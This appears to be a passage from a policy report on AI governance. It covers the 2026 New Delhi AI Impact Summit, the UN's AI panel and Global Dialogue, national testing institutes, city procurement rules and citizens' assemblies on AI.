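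The declaration's mild wording made agreement easy. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his country would "totally reject" global governance of AI. The United States was still able to endorse the declaration because it imposes no duties.

Reports disagree about the number of endorsers. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gave the earliest figure, 86 countries, on 21 February. Two days later Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported 88 countries and organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91, and Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus two organisations. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs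 (2026) has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The early figures were probably lower because governments kept joining after the summit. Singh and colleagues seem to have counted all 92 entries as countries.

### The Charter and the two commons

The declaration refers to several voluntary schemes, three of which are meant to help countries obtain AI, find good uses for it and check that it works.

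The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to the basic resources for building AI, such as computing power, datasets and open-source models. It also supports innovation suited to local needs. India, Egypt and Kenya led the working group behind it. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations as endorsers, while *India AI Summit*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, counts 22 countries. Both counts could be right if three of the 25 endorsers are organisations.

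The declaration assigns nobody to run the Charter and provides no money to carry it out, so a health ministry can't apply for computing time under it. The ministry could cite the Charter when asking a richer signatory for help, but the signatory would be free to refuse.

The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of AI projects that have already produced measurable benefits. Each entry uses the same format and lists the project's results, its partners, and the money, equipment and staff it needed. A district health service could use the collection to compare two tools for reading X-rays and rule out one that needs more specialists than the service employs. Small governments often have to rely on a seller's word for such details.

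India started the Impact Commons, and the Netherlands and Indonesia helped lead the working group. Carnegie India also contributed, so Singh and colleagues are not neutral judges of it, but they are frank that it still needs a permanent institution and stable funding, without which its entries will go out of date. They also want it to include failures. A health service can learn a lot from a project that another country abandoned, and a collection of only successes will make AI look easier to use than it is.

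CPPR describes the Trusted AI Commons as a shared collection of AI tests, auditing methods and ways to reduce bias, which any country can adapt to its own laws. Before buying an AI system for benefits, a small government could use these tools to test whether it treats two groups of applicants differently. India hosts the secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the tools. By February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed it, including Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and Britain but not the United States.

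India presumably pays for the secretariat, and contributors presumably pay for their own work. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, favoured an international funding facility, according to TelecomLive's *India keen on global repository of AI use cases, 'AI commons'*. The declaration does not include one. By contrast, companies used the summit to announce more than $200 billion of investment in India, including $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries for AI and data infrastructure.

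None of the three schemes imposes a penalty on a government that endorses it and then does nothing.

### Moving a courtroom tool to another country

Singh and colleagues' main example of reuse is Adalat AI, which transcribes hearings in Indian courts. They think it would suit many African courts because it needs few resources and their countries share India's common-law tradition. African courts are already piloting it. Suppose a district court in one of these countries finds the tool in the Impact Commons and wants to adopt it.

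The court first needs recordings of its own hearings, with accurate transcripts to compare against the tool's output. Witnesses may not have agreed to let a software developer hear them, so someone must decide which recordings the court can share. Usable data is scarce even in India, where World Economic Forum (2026) lists three persistent obstacles: a shortage of AI-ready open datasets, weak ways of finding valuable uses for AI, and a lack of protected environments for testing. It considers these problems common in poorer countries.

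A tool that understands Indian English may struggle with local accents or a witness who changes language mid-sentence. At the summit, 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes that the companies may choose their own tools and methods. The court may therefore find that two companies' results for the same language aren't comparable.

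The court should then run its own test. If the tool makes a serious mistake, such as dropping the word "not", in 1% of passages, then, as with the missing chips, checking 300 random passages would very probably reveal a mistake, but checking 50 would more likely miss it. The Trusted AI Commons could supply a method for the test, but the court would have to find the 300 passages and someone who speaks the language well enough to mark them.

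The tool's value depends largely on how much staff time it saves. As a hypothetical example, suppose a clerk takes three hours to type up one hour of hearings, and in India correcting the tool's draft takes one hour. A court with 20 hours of hearings a week would save 40 hours of work, about one full-time post. If unfamiliar accents in another country raise the correction time to two and a half hours, the saving falls to 10 hours, which may not cover the cost of equipment and training. Success in one country may therefore be a poor guide to results in another.

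Maintenance starts when the pilot ends. The developer's updates may make the model worse at the local language, so the court should repeat its test after every major update. If the software is open-source, the court may depend on volunteers to fix it. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* points out that large companies can use such volunteers' work for free, while governments invest little in sustaining it. It recommends expanding schemes like Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for the upkeep of open-source software. Maintenance needs funding every year, but donors usually prefer new projects.

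Finally, the court must know who is responsible for a wrong transcript. The Trusted AI Commons creates no liability, according to CPPR, so a person harmed by a mistake would have to rely on national law and the court's contract with the supplier. The contract should specify who corrects the record, who tells the parties in earlier cases and who pays for a new hearing.

A health service would go through the same steps with more at stake, since a wrong word in a patient's notes can lead to a wrong dose. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* argues that technical tools are necessary but countries also need the institutions and laws to use them. The court example supports this, because a shared collection can help the court choose and test the tool but helps much less with staff, upkeep or liability.

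### Results since February

The summit has so far produced mostly documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists 12, including the Charter, the framework for the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on AI governance. The Impact Commons had gone further by the end of April, when it contained documented projects, including Adalat AI, with notes on how others could copy them.

It is unclear whether any court, clinic or council has adopted a tool because of the commons, or whether the Charter has given any country more computing power. The African pilots of Adalat AI are encouraging, but the tool's developers might have arranged them anyway. The evidence would be convincing if a public service found a tool in the Impact Commons, tested it with methods from the Trusted AI Commons and was still using it a year later.

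The companies also promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use their AI systems. These could help a labour ministry see which jobs are changing. They would be less useful to a hospital that wants to know how often a particular system fails, because usage figures don't measure mistakes.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel examines the evidence on AI, and governments discuss it at the dialogue.

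The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts for three years from the secretary-general's nominees. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may come from the same country. They must review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military and publish a report every year. The report may inform policy but must not prescribe it.

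The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, much faster than the climate panel's cycle of six to seven years. Its main problem is that it cannot require a laboratory to answer questions or hand over documents. It also has no inside access like METR's at Anthropic, so it must work mainly with public evidence. It may also miss what happens in ordinary public services, since a hospital's experience with a faulty system will enter the research only if somebody records and publishes it.

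The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July. Every UN member can take part, so a country without an AI laboratory can question the United States and China directly. The chairs produce a non-binding summary of the meeting, and the next one is due in New York in 2027. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, an opinion article in UN Today argued that a binding global system was not imminent because UN decisions need agreement among states with competing interests. It suggested that the major powers could more realistically agree on risk thresholds, testing standards and ways to report incidents.

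The dialogue could help spread such an agreement, but the United States and China would have to reach it first. If they wrote a common definition of a serious incident, for instance, the dialogue would be a good place to offer it to other countries, which could otherwise end up with dozens of incompatible reporting forms.

### Using readiness to set priorities

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, sponsored by China, on helping countries build the capacity to use and govern AI. It encourages richer countries to share knowledge and support developing ones. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much any country should give.

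*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) proposes that countries seeking help use a readiness assessment to decide what to ask for first. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work for the World Internet Conference, which also published the 2025 case for a UN-centred system. Using public information up to the end of August 2026, their team judged whether each of 24 countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for each of 22 indicators, such as whether a country has rules for reporting AI incidents.

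| Area | Share of assessments that found stable arrangements |
| --- | --- |
| Laws and institutions | 51% |
| Monitoring and emergency response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, open models and supply chains | 27% |

Countries seem to find it easier to create rules and offices than to make them work. Sixteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six have them for reporting incidents and near misses. Fourteen take a stable part in international AI bodies, while seven have arrangements for warning other countries or holding joint exercises, so at least half of those 14 have neither.

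Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the results to choose five priorities for cooperation: comparable safety tests, checks on whether companies keep their commitments, shared incident reports, clearer responsibility for AI agents and open models, and help for countries with fewer resources. They suggest starting with small pilots, based partly on a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 in which several countries rehearsed their response to a disease outbreak. A similar exercise for AI could show whether a warning about a faulty model reaches hospitals.

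This is a sensible way to direct scarce help. A country that has a law but no incident reports would gain more from a working reporting office than from another set of principles. However, the assessment relies on public documents, so a country could score well for an emergency plan that its officials have never practised. It also covers thirteen rich countries but only three in the lower-middle- or low-income groups. Those three are about as ready overall as the upper-middle-income countries, but they are too few to show much about poorer countries in general.

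The indicators also describe national governments, which may have a well-staffed AI office while a rural hospital has no list of the systems it runs. An assessment for setting local priorities would have to include the hospital. It could cover whether staff know where to report a failure and whether anyone answered the last report.

### China's new organisation and the testing institutes

China first proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, about a week after the Geneva dialogue. Its purposes, which include making AI development beneficial, safe and fair, are too broad to show what the organization would check or whether it could act against a member that broke its rules.

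The organisation could turn Xi's offer of help with AI into training and equipment for poorer countries, which would give it an advantage over a forum that only publishes principles. Its members could also come to rely on Chinese models as a result. Alternative schemes led by India might give small countries more choice, though these countries would have to send their few AI specialists to more meetings.

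The national AI safety institutes have a narrower and more technical job. Their network grew out of the Seoul summit and includes bodies from Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU, among others. In July 2025 members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity problems. In February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on how to run automated tests. This agreement matters because two teams using different tasks or settings can reach different conclusions about the same model.

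The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates its work. The American member has changed its name twice, most recently in October 2026. The new names fit the American government's preference for standards over regulation, but they don't prove that the tests have become weaker.

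The network cannot order a laboratory to provide a model or delay a release. One member, the EU's AI Office, has such powers in its own market under European law. It can demand information from a company, evaluate its models and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The other members rely mostly on companies' cooperation.

Neither China nor India was among the network's first members, and Kenya is the only African member. Testing therefore remains concentrated in countries that can afford it. Canada has budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute, a small sum for an AI laboratory but a large one for many health ministries. The Trusted AI Commons could pass the institutes' methods on to poorer countries if the institutes contribute tools that a small team can run.

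### Whether access helps to control frontier AI

Critics say the New Delhi summit did not address the most serious dangers. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors" but that none of this reached the official outcome.

Defenders of the summit can reply that countries without access to AI have little reason to support controls on it. These countries may see a limit on frontier models as a way for rich countries to keep an advantage. Their cooperation matters because a laboratory could move a training run to a country that had rejected the limit, and smugglers could route chips through that country. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) urged India to use the summit for concrete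 ways of sharing AI's benefits, and presented safety and access as parts of the same aim.

Whether access to better AI wins a country's support for controls depends on the terms of access. Suppose a country loses 2 units of value by joining a system of controls, perhaps in data-centre business, but values the extra safety at 1 and access to better AI at 3. If other countries provide access whether or not it joins, refusing leaves it with 3 and joining leaves it with 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so it refuses. If it gets access only by joining, refusing leaves it with nothing and joining still leaves it with 2, so it joins.

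The New Delhi schemes follow the first pattern because they require nothing in return. They may create goodwill, which the calculation leaves out, but unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they are not a bargain. The reply to the critics is therefore a good argument for a different agreement but a weaker defence of the one governments endorsed.

A conditional bargain would give a country less reason to join if a free Chinese model already provided 2.5 of the 3 units, because the supplier could withhold only the remaining 0.5. Joining would leave the country with 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, less than the 2.5 it could have by staying out. Conditions would also increase a fear that many delegates brought to New Delhi. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French laboratory Mistral, argued there that every government and hospital needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI it uses.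 A safety bargain would leave part of that control with the supplier, and a country would have to trust the supplier not to cut off its hospitals over an unrelated dispute.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was more hopeful than Brakel. He told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and he hoped these would lead to binding international agreements. Voluntary sharing could contribute if it included the ability to test powerful models as well as use them. Singh and colleagues suggest that the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could start discussing an institution to audit AI models for countries and start-ups that can't afford to do it themselves. A health ministry could use the audits to choose a product, and governments without a laboratory would gain their own evidence about frontier risks.

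## City governments that set their own rules for AI

A city decides which AI systems its own staff may use, and it can set conditions when it buys one. Some cities have used these ordinary powers to make rules for AI, although cities have no seat at the UN's Global Dialogue and no part in the talks between the United States and China.

### Why global rules might need cities

Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of the GovLab, a research group that studies new ways of governing, made the case for local rules during the Bletchley Park summit. In *AI Globalism and AI Localism* (2023), he accepts that AI crosses borders and that countries must coordinate, but argues that a global approach will be relevant and effective only if local experiments inform and complement it. He and Mona Sloane had earlier coined the term "AI localism" for both AI governance by cities and regions and the view that global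 rules need this local work.

Local rules clearly complement global ones, since they can settle questions that no treaty will cover, such as whether a housing officer may paste a tenant's letter into a chatbot. It is harder to show that local experiments inform global rules, because someone has to pass the lessons on to the people who write those rules. In one good example, Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms in 2018, and the European Union's model clauses for buying AI build on them, according to the Public Buyers Community (2023), an EU network for public purchasers. The EU clauses are a voluntary template, so Amsterdam's terms have not become law, but any public buyer can now use them.

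Local control doesn't guarantee good decisions. *AI Localism in Practice*, by Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, describes how Toronto commissioned the company Sidewalk Labs to collect data about people in a waterfront district through sensors and cameras. Residents distrusted the plan because it was unclear who would have access to the data, and the project ended in May 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Marcucci and colleagues want national policy to give cities a common direction.

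### The AI Localism Canvas

*The AI Localism Canvas* (Verhulst, Young and Sloane, 2021) offers officials a framework with seven themes for identifying, sorting and assessing local AI measures.

| Theme | City example | Practical force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles and rights | The University of Montréal consulted 500 residents, experts and others on a declaration of ten principles | Non-binding |
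| Procurement | Berkeley, California, makes city agencies set out the risks and benefits of surveillance technology | Agencies need permission before they buy |
| Engagement | Washington DC used an AI tool to gather views at a public listening session in July 2025 | Advice to the city |
| Laws and policies | San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition | Binding on the agencies |
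| Accountability and oversight | Oakland, California, has a commission of nine experts on privacy and surveillance | Advice to the city council |
| Transparency | Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020 | Gives information but sets no limits |
| Literacy | Manchester held roadshows to teach residents about AI | None |

The Canvas is useful for finding gaps. For example, a city with good principles but no purchasing rules would see that nothing obliges its suppliers to follow those principles. But a city could have an entry under every theme and still run a system that refuses benefits unfairly. Marcucci, González Alarcón and Verhulst (2025), in *AI Localism*, consider whether the framework could also guide cities on what to do. That would require evidence of which measures work, and cities have produced little of it.

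In *Local governments are using AI without clear rules or policies*, Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 26 of the 170 local governments they studied, all of which used AI, had published an AI policy by May 2023. More have probably done so since. The team also surveyed people in Australia, Spain and the United States and found that 68% did not know that local governments have, or could have, such policies, which makes them unlikely to complain when an official breaks one.

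### Measures in four cities

Reykjavík sorts AI tools into four classes that follow a national data-security framework, according to the September instalment of The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025). City staff can use open tools with public data. Widely used tools need the city's approval and extra data checks, and staff may use highly protected tools only in particular circumstances and under strict supervision. The city prohibits tools in the fourth class. A clerk might use an open tool to shorten a public notice but need a highly protected tool, under supervision, for a child-protection file.

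The rule gives staff a default answer when they might otherwise guess. The GovLab concludes that tiers like these work better than blanket rules. This is plausible, but the GovLab gives no figures on whether staff follow the tiers or whether data leaks have fallen.

Amsterdam has several AI measures, including a vision it published in November 2024 after dialogues in which residents raised concerns about reliability, justice and the climate. The vision has no penalty because it is a statement of principles for everyone in the city. According to the August instalment of The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025), officials were using it to write more detailed policies for city employees. The alderman responsible for IT said that Amsterdam does not see AI as "an existential threat", a view Amodei does not share. The city's principles cover ordinary uses of AI and do not address frontier risks.

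In January 2025 Amsterdam merged its algorithm register into a national one, which now lists over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public organisations, according to Human x AI Europe's *Governing Urban AI from the Frontline* (2026), an article by a conference organiser. The article cites a report that found most registers contain no evaluations or results, so a resident may learn that an algorithm exists but not how often it is wrong.

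Manchester's People's Panel for AI began with public roadshows, where university researchers explained the basics of AI and then discussed familiar uses, such as students' essays and social care. The programme creates no new duties, but it could help residents recognise AI mistakes and take part in panels later. The GovLab reports no results. The organisers could measure one effect by asking people to spot errors in a chatbot's answer before and after a roadshow.

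Under its AI action plan, New York City set up a steering committee, wrote guidance and trained staff. The city reported that within a year it had started or completed 31 of the plan's 37 proposed actions. That figure combines finished work with work that had barely begun, and it counts what officials did without showing whether New Yorkers received better decisions.

### What a purchasing contract can demand

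A city can give its principles legal force by writing them into contracts, because it can take a supplier to court for breaking them. Purchasing matters because few cities make their own AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found that five of the seven American cities covered by its interviews could not develop AI systems themselves.

Marcucci and colleagues describe a Texas school board that bought an algorithm for rating teachers without securing enough information about it. Trade-secret protection concealed how the algorithm reached its ratings, so the teachers could not challenge them. A contract could have required the supplier to explain each rating.

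It could also have required test results. A city can make a supplier prove that its system is accurate on the city's own past cases before the city pays, and repeat the test after every major update. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* explains that the EU's model clauses include testing, documentation and continuous monitoring. The clauses don't cover payment or liability, so a city that adopts them must decide for itself what a failed test will cost the supplier.

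The Australian government's model contract clauses are a good starting point for rules on incident notice. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), they require a supplier to tell the buyer if its AI system harms people or property, disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law. A city could add a deadline and require the supplier to pass on warnings from the laboratory whose model it uses. This would fix one of the gaps that can keep an international warning from protecting a hospital patient.

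The same clauses require a "circuit breaker" that lets the buyer stop the system immediately. The city also needs a legal right to leave the contract without paying for the remaining years, and to take its data and records with it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, notes that some government AI contracts last a decade or more, far longer than a frontier model stays current.

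If the supplier breaks these terms, the city can withhold payment, cancel the contract or sue. The White House Accord gives the US government none of these remedies against an AI laboratory. But the contract protects only the people the city serves, and the city can enforce it only if someone at city hall notices the breach.

### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023 the city of San José, in Silicon Valley, asked AI companies how their products used data and protected privacy. The companies were reluctant to answer, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. Other public agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in the first week of November, as ministers gathered at Bletchley Park. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, including some in Canada, Britain and Spain.

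Members of the GovAI Coalition share contract terms so that each city doesn't have to write its own. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), published by the coalition, describes a Vendor Agreement that an agency attaches to its purchasing contract. The agreement has ten provisions, including ones on performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. It also requires the supplier to fill in an AI FactSheet, which the coalition compares to the nutrition facts on food, and keep it up to date.

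Those facts are often missing. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who sold or bought AI systems. They scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects. Sixteen received full marks for explaining intended use, but 22 received the lowest mark for training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as word error rate. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", a figure of little use to a buyer without details of the test.

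The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, so suppliers treat them partly as advertisements and worry about lawsuits and competitors if they disclose too much. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition's leaders, still value the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation. That seems right, provided the buyer then asks for the missing numbers and writes them into the contract.

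In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells argues that governments wrongly assume a public buyer has more power than its supplier. The buyer has to control its own staff's use of the system as well as the supplier's conduct. It also relies on standards written by industry, and the supplier often sets the benchmarks and controls the assessment of its own work. The FactSheets' lack of detail supports his argument. A city can reduce the problem by choosing the test cases and grading the answers itself, but it needs skilled people to do so.

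San José is now using a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition plans to raise money partly from private sponsors. If AI suppliers become sponsors, the coalition will face the same difficulty as laboratory evaluators who depend on the companies they assess. It could avoid this by refusing money from companies that sell to its members.

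### Stage gates for a benefits agent

Yigitcanlar's team at Queensland University of Technology has proposed a stage-gate framework for deciding whether to use AI, in which a project must meet set criteria before it moves to the next stage. Human x AI Europe draws three questions from it for the city to answer at each gate: who is responsible when the system fails, how staff will notice if it gets worse, and how they will go back to the old way of working. The project stops unless the city can answer all three.

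A city might use an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of tasks with other software, to read benefit applications, ask for missing documents and recommend decisions. Rotterdam's experience with AI in its welfare system is a reason for caution. In 2017 the city began using an AI system to predict which welfare recipients would commit fraud. The system flagged women, young people, parents and people with poor Dutch as high risk, according to Yigitcanlar and colleagues. Rotterdam suspended it in 2021 after an outside ethics review.

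At the assessment stage, officials first ask what problem the agent would solve. If claims are late because the form is confusing, a better form would be cheaper. If the agent still looks useful, they test it on, say, 1,000 closed claims. Experienced staff decide these claims again without seeing the agent's answers, because the old decisions may reflect prejudice. Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of the 900 claims from fluent speakers and 12% of the 100 claims from people who need language help. That is 30 errors, or 3% overall. This agent would meet a contract that required only an overall error rate below 5%, so the city should set a limit for each group.

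Approval requires a named official to decide what the agent may do alone. The agent might approve simple claims, for instance, while a person decides every refusal and every case of suspected fraud. That person needs enough time to disagree with the agent. If it recommends 400 refusals a week and two officers have 30 hours each to review them, they get nine minutes per claim, which is too little for a complicated one. The city must also keep enough trained staff to process claims by hand. If it dismisses them to save money, it will hardly be able to use its right to switch off the agent.

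Monitoring begins on the first day of use. Appeals are one source of evidence, but they miss claimants who don't know they can appeal or are too ill to try. Staff should therefore check a random sample of decisions every week and compare refusal rates between groups. The agent's logs must record which documents it read and why it recommended refusal.

Revision may mean changing the agent's instructions, limiting its tasks or retiring it. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the agent should return to the assessment stage. When staff find a systematic error, they also have to reopen past cases and repay people who lost money. A compulsory review every six months would have given Rotterdam several chances to stop its system before 2021, but reviewers would have missed the bias unless they compared the system's results across groups.

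The team published the framework only in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether it prevents bad decisions. Human x AI Europe adds that the framework's methods for involving residents remain underdeveloped. European cities will soon have a legal reason to do much of this work anyway, because from 2 December 2027 the EU's AI Act will apply its rules for high-risk systems to AI that affects access to public services.

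### Small buyers and joint purchasing

The benefits example assumes a city with lawyers, testers and a cooperative supplier, but many cities have none of these. According to Human x AI Europe's summary, School of Cities' *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (2026), a University of Toronto report, found that Canadian municipalities depend heavily on outside suppliers and that federal and provincial policies have had little effect on them. A town that asks for too much may also end up with no supplier. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

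Cities can gain bargaining power by buying together. Suppose a supplier must spend $100,000 to produce proper test results. It will refuse to do this for one town whose contract would earn it $40,000, but if 20 such towns demand the same results, it stands to earn $800,000 and has a good reason to comply. The towns can also share the cost of checking the results. An independent assessment that costs $60,000 is more than many small towns can afford, but 30 of them could pay $2,000 each.

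Several schemes make joint purchasing easier. The GovAI Coalition and the purchasing company Pavilion opened an AI Contract Hub in February 2025 to help agencies find and reuse contracts. In Texas, the regional purchasing programme TXShare has awarded contracts for more than 70 uses of AI, which local governments can join without running their own tenders. Its press release stresses speed, which will appeal to overworked officials but could tempt them to skip the local assessment. A shared test can show whether an AI benefits agent leaks personal data, but not whether it can handle one city's housing rules or the languages its residents speak.

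Cities don't gain bargaining power just by joining a large coalition. Hundreds of agencies had joined by the time Kuehnert and colleagues did their study, yet more than half of the FactSheets the researchers examined had no performance results. Suppliers could leave the results out because agencies would still consider buying from them. The Federation of American Scientists wants American states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. If cities did the same and turned away suppliers who left out performance results, those suppliers would lose sales.

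Joint purchasing has much less influence on how laboratories train their models. Even if all 900 agencies refused to buy a model that failed their tests, its developer could still finish training it, use it internally and sell it to everyone else. A purchasing contract would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because there was not yet a product for cities to refuse.

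## Citizens' assemblies on AI, global and local

When a city buys an AI system, officials and suppliers settle the terms, and most residents never hear about them. A citizens' assembly gives residents a part in such decisions by choosing some of them by lot to study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have used assemblies for climate policy and constitutional change, and supporters now want them for AI at every level from regional to global.

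### How an assembly works

An assembly usually goes through six steps:

1. Organisers invite people at random. Belgium sent 16,000 invitations to fill a panel of 60 on AI, according to Agence Europe (2024).
2. They draw the members from the people who accept, balancing the group by traits such as age, sex, education and region.
3. Members hear evidence, ideally from experts who disagree with one another.
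4. They discuss it in small groups, with facilitators who make sure that everyone can speak.
5. They write recommendations and vote on them.
6. The sponsor, usually a government, replies, preferably in public and with reasons for anything it rejects.

Balancing matters because some people are much more likely to accept an invitation than others. Suppose 800 people volunteer for 60 places and 560 of them are graduates, in a country where 40% of adults have a degree. A simple draw would select about 42 graduates. With quotas, the organisers would draw 24 members from the 560 graduates and 36 from the other 240 volunteers. However, quotas can't correct for a trait that nobody measures, such as enthusiasm for AI.

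Sixty people are too few for a precise opinion poll. If 60% of a random sample that size backed a proposal, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. An assembly is more useful for finding out what people think, and why, once they have heard the arguments.

A deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, uses a larger sample and takes less time than a citizens' assembly. Organisers survey the participants before and after a weekend of discussion, and also survey a control group that doesn't take part. If support for a proposal rises by 9 points among participants and 3 points in the control group, the discussion probably accounts for about 6 of the 9 points.

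### Proposals for a global assembly

The University of Oxford and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, held a conference in July 2024 on setting up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024) describes the assembly's purpose as giving citizens a "sustainable and legitimate voice" in global governance. A lottery would choose members to represent the world's population.

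Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, ran a workshop there on an assembly for AI. It was part of a project that used interviews and focus groups to explore which AI questions an assembly could address, how to include people fairly and how to give the results some influence. *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* (2024) explains that the project also asked which institutions the assembly should connect to. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which did not exist then, would now be an obvious candidate. Participants in a consultation by the campaign group Atlas Movement wanted an assembly to help set the main principles of an AI treaty.

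The model for these plans is a climate assembly that met online in 2021, around the COP26 summit. Its organisers picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population, and local groups recruited people near each one. If a 100-member assembly on AI matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Countries without a frontier laboratory would therefore have most of the seats, unlike in the talks between Washington and Beijing. But some members might be afraid to criticise their own governments.

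The cost would depend mainly on languages and travel. To illustrate roughly with invented prices, paying 100 members $10 an hour for 60 hours would cost $60,000. An interpreter for each member at $50 an hour would add $300,000, and three in-person meetings at $3,000 per member per meeting would add $900,000. These are small sums for a group of governments. By one count, the EU has put more than €25 million into nine recent research projects on deliberative democracy, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

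### The argument for working locally

In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) oppose putting large sums into a single global assembly. They wrote shortly before the Paris summit, when several proposals for one were circulating. Chwalisz herself supports citizens' assemblies and runs DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes them.

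Verhulst and Chwalisz mainly object that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level to act on the findings. They add that global exercises tend to produce advice too broad to use. The climate assembly's declaration contained seven high-level statements, one of which called on everyone to affirm and enforce the Paris agreement. They find it hard to identify any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for the participants.

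They would share the money among four alternatives:

- **Local and regional assemblies.** Residents, officials and experts would work on policy for a government or another institution, such as a university that needs rules on students' use of AI.
- **Assemblies on EU policy.** These could be EU-wide, or a series of national assemblies that all discuss the same question.
- **Training.** Local people would learn about AI, its ethical problems and how to govern it.
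- **Local data governance.** Communities would control their data under their own customs and laws, in a form that still works with global standards. One example is an experiment by the Serpentine, a London arts institution, in the collective control of a dataset of choral singing.

Verhulst and Chwalisz expect people to trust a process more when they can see and influence the decision. They add that people in different countries may have different values about AI in health care, and that a single global recommendation could hide these differences. They present local deliberation as a complement to global governance, as Verhulst did in his earlier essay on AI localism.

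### Results from resident panels

Taking part in an assembly often changes people's opinions, but the results much less often change a policy or an AI model.

| Exercise | Participants | Known effect on policy or models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | One principle used in a later commercial model |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | No product change named |
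| Taiwan's deliberative poll, 2024 | About 450 people | A law on scam advertising followed |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people | No clear effect |
| Meta's forum on personalised AI, 2024 | 887 people in five countries | No product change named |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | About 1,000 people per round | Organisers report use by laboratories and governments |
| Industry forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in two countries | No product change named |
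| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people | 20 published proposals |

Belgium held its panel over three weekends while it chaired meetings of EU ministers in 2024. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three and describe them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. Members tried or watched 15 AI applications, heard from more than 40 experts and voted on nine broad messages. The first, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should assist workers and not replace them.

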